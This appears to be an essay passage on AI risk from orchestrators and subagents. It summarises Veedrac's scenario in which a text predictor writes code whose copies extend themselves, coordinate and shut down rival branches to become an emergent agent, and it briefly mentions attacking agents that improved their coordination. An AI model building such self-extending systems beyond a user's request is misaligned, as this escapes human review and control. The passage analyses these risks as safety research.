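In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, Veedrac considers a danger that remains when the model itself isn't an agent. A user has a very good text predictor with no memory, long-term plans or wishes. The user asks how to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, it outputs a few lines of code.

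The code is an orchestrator with fan-out. It prompts the model for a list of ideas, has separate copies turn each idea into a program, and runs the programs. The model had learned to give good answers, and it wrote this code because a program that tries many ideas is a good answer to the question, not out of a desire for power or copies of itself.

In the essay's main ending, the user reads the code and doesn't run it. Veedrac then imagines what could happen if the user did run it. One copy generates a fix for the poor coordination among the copies. Others add error handling and a shared database, and the best organized branch shuts down the rest. The resulting system behaves like an agent, although nobody trained the model to be one. Veedrac argues that strong optimization is the underlying danger and that it does harm through agents.

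The first step is now common. Recursive language models write loops that call other models, and Claude Code's workflows use programs to start subagents. The later steps are much less certain. Qwen3-Coder, for example, did worse with deeper recursion. The agents in the July attack improved their own coordination, but OpenAI had trained their model for persistence and collaboration, so the attack doesn't show that a mere predictor would do the same.

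The mathematics of selection also limits the argument. Best-of-n can't make any particular output more than *n* times as likely. If a model writes a dangerous self-extending program once in a million answers, the best of 100 will be such a program at most once in 10,000 times, even if the scorer always prefers it. A search that builds on partial results has no such limit. Suppose the program requires five unusual steps, each with a 1% chance. One attempt gets all five with a probability of one in ten billion, and 500 complete attempts barely help. With 100 tries at each step and a perfect scorer, the same 500 tries per step-by-step search succeed about

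(1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰)⁵ ≈ 10%

of the time. Veedrac's worry therefore applies more to iterative search, and to orchestrators that build on their subagents' results, than to repeated sampling.

The scoring criterion matters as much as the strength of the search. A search for a faster sorting program is unlikely to return an agent if the test only runs each candidate on lists of numbers. A search for the most effective plan to get something done by tomorrow is more likely to return one, because the most effective plan may be an agent. Veedrac's and Drexler's arguments are closest here, since both depend on how open-ended the objective is. In Veedrac's example, the open-ended objective comes from a user's innocent question. The two differ on how likely developers are to keep objectives narrow.

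A plan has no effect until it is carried out. If a person reads a model's script before running it, the model's search still can't affect the world directly. Software that runs whatever code the model writes removes that barrier, so giving an orchestrator permission to run commands makes delegation more agentic even if the model itself hasn't improved.

### Voices within one chain of thought

The positions so far assume a clear difference between one run and several, which Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) question in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They say reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B simulate several perspectives within a single chain of thought, and that these perspectives question, check and reconcile one another's claims. They call this a "society of thought" and say the models don't improve simply by thinking for longer.

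Two findings support this. When researchers rewarded base models only for accurate reasoning, the models produced more of this conversational behavior. When researchers prompted and amplified conversation between several parties, accuracy on hard reasoning tasks improved. Evans and colleagues conclude that the conversational structure causes part of the models' advantage. They also imagine that one of these perspectives, when it meets a problem it can't solve, could start a society of its own that dissolves once the problem is solved.

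If this is right, a team of subagents partly moves an existing conversation into separate contexts. A single agent may already have been debating with itself, which would help explain why debate teams did no better on average than single agents in Tran and Kiela's experiments at ordinary budgets.

But the second finding shows that writing in a conversational form can help, and this may have a simpler explanation. Starting a sentence with an objection makes the model check its last step, and that check may be what improves the answer. One novelist can write a convincing argument between four characters. Calling the voices a society describes the text well but explains little about how the model produced it.

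The voices also lack most of the features in the table. All of them appear in one context, so none can keep information from another or continue after that context ends. They have no separate tools or permissions, so a developer can't let one voice browse the web and forbid another from doing so. If one voice proposes deleting a file, any objection from another appears in the same text before the run acts. Two subagents, by contrast, can act at the same time, and each might not learn what the other did until both have finished.

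The distinction between one run and several is therefore weak for reasoning and much stronger for action. Researchers could test this by taking a task that one model solves through internal debate and giving each perspective its own context, with the same total tokens and no tools. Any change in the score would come from the separation. They could then give only one of the runs a tool that changes files and see whether another run can get that run to make a change it was never assigned.
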